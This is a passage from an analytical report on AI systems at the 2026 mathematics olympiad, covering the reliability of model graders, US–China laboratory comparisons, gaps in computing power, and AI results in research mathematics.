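Repeated votes from one model can be even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. NVIDIA's 16 judgments came from only two checkpoints, both trained from the same model, but their errors still differed in useful ways. The imitation checkpoint alone accepted eight incorrect proofs in the audit. The reinforcement checkpoint rejected six of them, while the general checkpoint would have rejected only two. A judge's value to a panel depends on which errors it catches, which is hard to predict from who trained it.

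### Scores with no human grader

A model grader's "pass" is more reliable when most of the proofs it grades are correct. When Grayzel's three models had to agree, they passed 7% of the proofs that humans failed and 78% of those that humans passed. About one pass in seven was wrong because only about a third of the proofs were good. If the same models graded proofs from a system that was right 90% of the time, only about 1% of their passes would be wrong. This assumes the same error rates, which is optimistic because a stronger system's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

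This supports the full marks that model graders gave the strongest public models on the 2026 problems. For example, most of the 18 Claude Opus 5 proofs that no human marked are probably correct. But two of the three graders in that test were also Claude models, which may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proofs. A panel of models from three companies might not have been much more reliable, given what Hossain and colleagues found.

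Scores that depend on partial credit deserve more caution. If DeepSeek V4 Flash's score in Cline's test were two points too high, as NVIDIA's estimates were, its gold would become silver.

Model graders can still be useful for comparing systems. *Beyond Benchmarks* points out that a noisy grader can rank models correctly on average if it doesn't favour any of them, but that absolute claims require accurate marks. A score of 42 out of 42 is an absolute claim, but Huawei's and RedNote's scores don't depend on a model grader's accuracy because coordinators marked their proofs. Errors by the companies' own verifiers could have wasted computation or led them to submit a worse proof, but could not have raised the official score.

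### What improves the graders

Some models can grade better without further training. Ospanov and colleagues developed a method called MABGrader, in which a model first writes a case for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair these cases are over 16 rounds, focusing on marks whose cases it has rated highly but also returning to ones it has rarely tried. Compared with grading a proof 16 times in the ordinary way and taking the most common mark, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57. DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement stayed at 0.66. The method requires a reference solution, so a system couldn't use it to choose a proof during a contest.

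Training on flawed proofs also helped, but agreement stayed low when the grader had no reference material. Qwen3.5-27B's agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with that material and from −0.11 to 0.06 without it. The training data included the 2025 USAMO problems, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

Some automated graders agree with humans more often when given more computation. Grayzel found that GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with human pass/fail decisions rose from 72% to 84% when it reasoned for longer. On another sample, requiring three separate runs to agree raised the model's agreement with humans from 85% to 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with about four times as much reasoning.

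Code can catch errors that a whole panel of models misses when reading a proof. The harness in *AutoFyn Technical Report* searches for counterexamples and checks calculations with symbolic algebra. Either method can refute a step but not confirm a whole proof. A counterexample search might have exposed the false proof that NVIDIA's verifier accepted unanimously.

Human markers are still needed to find out how often the grading models are wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and the errors that judges share. Cline, NVIDIA and the AutoFyn testers have published their proofs, so experts could mark a random sample of those that the grading models passed. The sample would need to be fairly large, because if one in ten of the passed proofs were flawed, a sample of 30 would still have about a 4% chance of containing none of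 them.

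## What the scores show about Chinese and American laboratories

The two perfect scores show that strong mathematical AI has spread widely among Chinese companies. Some commentators also took them as a sign that China had overtaken the United States in AI, but the evidence better supports the view of Deedy Das, the investor who ran an unofficial test of the same problems. Das thought the olympiad had become too easy for the strongest systems, so a score of 42 could no longer distinguish between them.

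### Two readings of July

Talk of China overtaking America in AI began before the olympiad results. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) appeared on 17 July, the day after the second exam. It was about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had just beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. By 22 July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) was describing American AI policy as being at a crossroads.

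O'Sullivan (2026), in *Chinese artificial intelligence conquers the mathematics Olympics*, applied the idea to the olympiad and called the scores a sign of "a technological overtaking that the West can no longer ignore". But O'Sullivan also conceded that one benchmark doesn't demonstrate overall Chinese superiority, which takes back most of the claim.

Das wrote that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math", as AFP reported. The test behind this remark was weak because Das named no grader, but better tests have since supported the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available that week, proved all six problems in Lean with an ordinary coding agent, and graders passed all 24 of Claude Opus 5's prose proofs.

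Once several systems can reach the maximum score, a short test gives little evidence of which is best. Suppose one system solves 99% of olympiad problems and another solves 90%, so the second fails ten times as often. On six problems, the first would get full marks 94% of the time and the second 53% of the time. Both would score the maximum of 42 in about half of all contests.

### Who was missing from the official marks

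In the known official results, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote each scored 42, and the American entrant, NVIDIA, which mainly makes chips, scored 30. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't announced official scores for 2026, and neither have DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's best-known model developers. The official results therefore don't show how the two countries' leading laboratories compare.

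OpenAI may have seen little to gain from entering. In May, one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, for points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than the number of points. Nine mathematicians verified the argument, and Liu reports that many consider the result worthy of a top journal. After that, a perfect score in a school contest would have added much less to OpenAI's reputation than it did to RedNote's.

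Comparing the laboratories by country also overlooks how much they borrow from each other. NVIDIA, an American company, trained its system partly with proofs and training methods from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

### One American and one Chinese model in the same software

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* offers a more direct comparison. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 first in OpenAI's Codex and then in its own harness, using the 2026 mathematics, physics, informatics and chemistry olympiads and 50 problems from the undergraduate Putnam contest. The Putnam results are provisional.

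| Test (maximum) | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Kimi K3 in Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol in Humanize | Kimi K3 in Humanize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics olympiad (6 problems) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Physics olympiad (30 points) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Informatics olympiad (600 points) | 562 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Chemistry olympiad (100 points) | 87.8 | 65.0 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Putnam problems in Lean (50 problems) | 46 | 4 | 50 | 47 |

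In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 score the same on the physics olympiad, but Kimi K3 does far worse on the Putnam problems. In Humanize, the two models score almost the same on every test. Codex is an OpenAI product, so it may suit GPT-5.6 Sol better, and some of Kimi K3's deficit there may have little to do with mathematics.

This comparison weakens the case that Chinese laboratories are overtaking American ones. Kimi K3 was the main evidence for this in July, but it needed an elaborate harness to do what GPT-5.6 Sol did without one. Huawei and RedNote both entered complete systems, so their scores don't show whether the underlying models were as strong as the best American ones.

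### The gap on other measures

Broader comparisons usually express the gap in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched it. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore led in models that anyone can download, but American companies led overall.

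By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, so the American lead that Axios described as erased was still about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day each day between releases.

Other estimates range from four months to ten:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026 on its index of general capability.
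- The UK AI Security Institute compared models on cybersecurity tasks. According to Import AI (2026), it found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind after tests in April, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.
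- *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers.

The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new ones. The olympiad problems were new, so Huawei and RedNote deserve more credit for their scores than they would for the same scores on an old benchmark. But the problems were too easy to show whether the best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones.

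Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (孙, 2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. Percentages can make a gap look small when scores are near the maximum. If one model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 92, the second is about 6% behind but makes four times as many mistakes.

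Rankings also change quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other index, the Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index by 4 December. Part of that change may come from the index, because Artificial Analysis replaces some of its tests between versions.

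All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, including Celia's competition agent and RedNote's contest system. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### The computing gap

American companies have a much larger lead in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimated the buildings' power capacity by counting cooling units in satellite images, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

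A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common unit of comparison. Horinger therefore has the power of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Comparing the largest sites doesn't give national totals, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

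Olympiad scores can't show this gap because solving the problems takes so little computation. NVIDIA's run took about 4,800 GPU-hours. Cottier and Bye estimate that Nvidia's B200 chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s. If the similar chips in NVIDIA's run did the same, Horinger could repeat that run in about nine minutes using all its chips. Any large Chinese technology company has enough computing power for such a run, and a company with ten times as many chips would have little use for the extra ones on six problems.

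The shortage may matter more for the next generation of models. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists three American resources that Chinese developers have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, used as training material. In November, the US government and American laboratories moved to block all three. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. Nothing published shows whether Huawei or RedNote used any of the three resources for the olympiad.

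### Why research tests more than a contest

A contest problem comes with a lot of implicit information. Problem 6 of 2026 asked for a proof that a sequence repeats, so contestants knew that it does. They also knew that a proof existed, that it needed only school-level methods, and that a good student could find and write it in a few hours.

A researcher has none of these assurances. The Jacobian conjecture is that a function built from polynomials never sends two different points to the same place if it passes a certain test at every point. Mathematicians spent decades looking for a proof. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample in three dimensions, so the proof didn't exist. Contestants asked to "prove that" a statement holds know from the start that it is true.

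Sometimes the only difference between an olympiad problem and an open problem is whether the solver knows that a solution exists. Liu's example is an open problem from Erdős's collection that an AI system solved in January. It turned out to be the same as a question from China's 2012 selection test for the olympiad team.

Research proofs can also be far longer. In Axiom's records for three Putnam problems, the longest Lean proof had 1,333 lines. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has about 230,000. Line counts depend on the writer's style, but a project of this size gives a system many more chances to build on a wrong lemma and waste the work that follows.

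Research mathematics also has no marking scheme, whereas at the olympiad a few coordinators with a prepared scheme can settle a score in one meeting. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, withdrew three within days because of a sign error, and revised another 14. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify, a checking system that Liu describes, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed.

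Success rates are also much lower. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems, whereas the strongest public models solve nearly every olympiad problem.

Chinese researchers have also looked for harder tests. On 5 November, a team from Moonshot AI, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute published TCSExam. It has 100 questions in theoretical computer science, 20 of which ask for complete proofs of theorems from recent papers. According to 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026), no model the team tested solved an open conjecture by itself. Unreleased American models did so in the same field less than three weeks later.

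### Research mathematics since July

The table lists the main AI research results in mathematics since the olympiad month. Liu dates most of the American ones.

| Month (2026) | Laboratory or team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | Alpöge (Anthropic), with Claude | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions |
| August | OpenAI | Ten open problems, all with Lean proofs |
| September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force |
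| October | OpenAI | 722 manuscripts |
| October | Great Bay University, with a Shanghai AI Laboratory model | Three-dimensional Ghys conjecture |
| November | Moonshot AI | Record for a problem about networks |
| November | Alpöge (Anthropic), with Claude | Riemann hypothesis |
| November | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI | Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force |
| November | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | VP ≠ VNP |
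| December | Google DeepMind | A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture |

VP ≠ VNP is about how hard certain quantities are to calculate. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a large table. The two proofs, described in Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), show that no comparably fast method using additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. The problem had been open since the late 1970s.

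The DeepMind result is the newest. 新智元's *刚刚，谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that an internal version of Gemini 4 produced a 261-page proof of the 1984 conjecture, and that the proof has passed a check in Lean.

The best Chinese result is the proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, which had been open for more than 30 years. Xu Disheng's team worked on it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's model Shusheng S2, and a Peking University team checked the proof formally, according to 每日经济新闻's *中国科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model* (2026) calls the conjecture the first world-class mathematical problem solved by a Chinese model.

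Moonshot AI's result is smaller. The task was to join 124 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. 郑 (2026) reports in *姚期智杨植麟首次联手给 AI 出的博士级题目，Kimi 多画出了「关键一条边」* that Kimi beat the record of 629 lines by one.

On this record, American laboratories are well ahead. They have more results in more fields, including results on several of the most famous problems in mathematics. Human help doesn't explain the difference, because people also directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis and the unforced Navier–Stokes problem. If Chinese laboratories were only three months behind in research mathematics, one of them should have matched OpenAI's ten August results by early November, and none seems to have done so.

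The record is not a controlled test, though, because laboratories choose their own problems and publish their successes. Chinese companies may also have put less effort into pure mathematics. Computing power probably matters as well. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. That is about a century of work for one agent. But 新智元's *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* reports that most of the October proofs took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. A strong model may therefore matter more than a large number of agents.

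### Many developers and cheap models

The olympiad scores are better evidence of how many Chinese companies can build such systems. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. Some of these companies are unexpected AI developers. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. RedNote, a social media company with a perfect olympiad score, fits this pattern.

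Small Chinese models have also reached gold level. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SU-01 did so on the 2025 problems, and the very cheap DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on the 2026 problems, according to Cline's unofficial marking. Reaching gold level no longer requires a giant model or a large budget. These models have open weights, so other developers can build on them.

Chinese models have a smaller price advantage among the most capable models, and they are not always the cheapest choice for hard mathematics. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Kimi K3 and cost less. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

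Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that it is too simple to say China will inevitably catch up, and that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. If so, the number of Chinese developers could be a weakness as well as a strength, because it makes another surprise like RedNote's more likely but divides a limited supply of chips among dozens of companies. Few of them could spare enough chips to run 10,000 agents on one problem.
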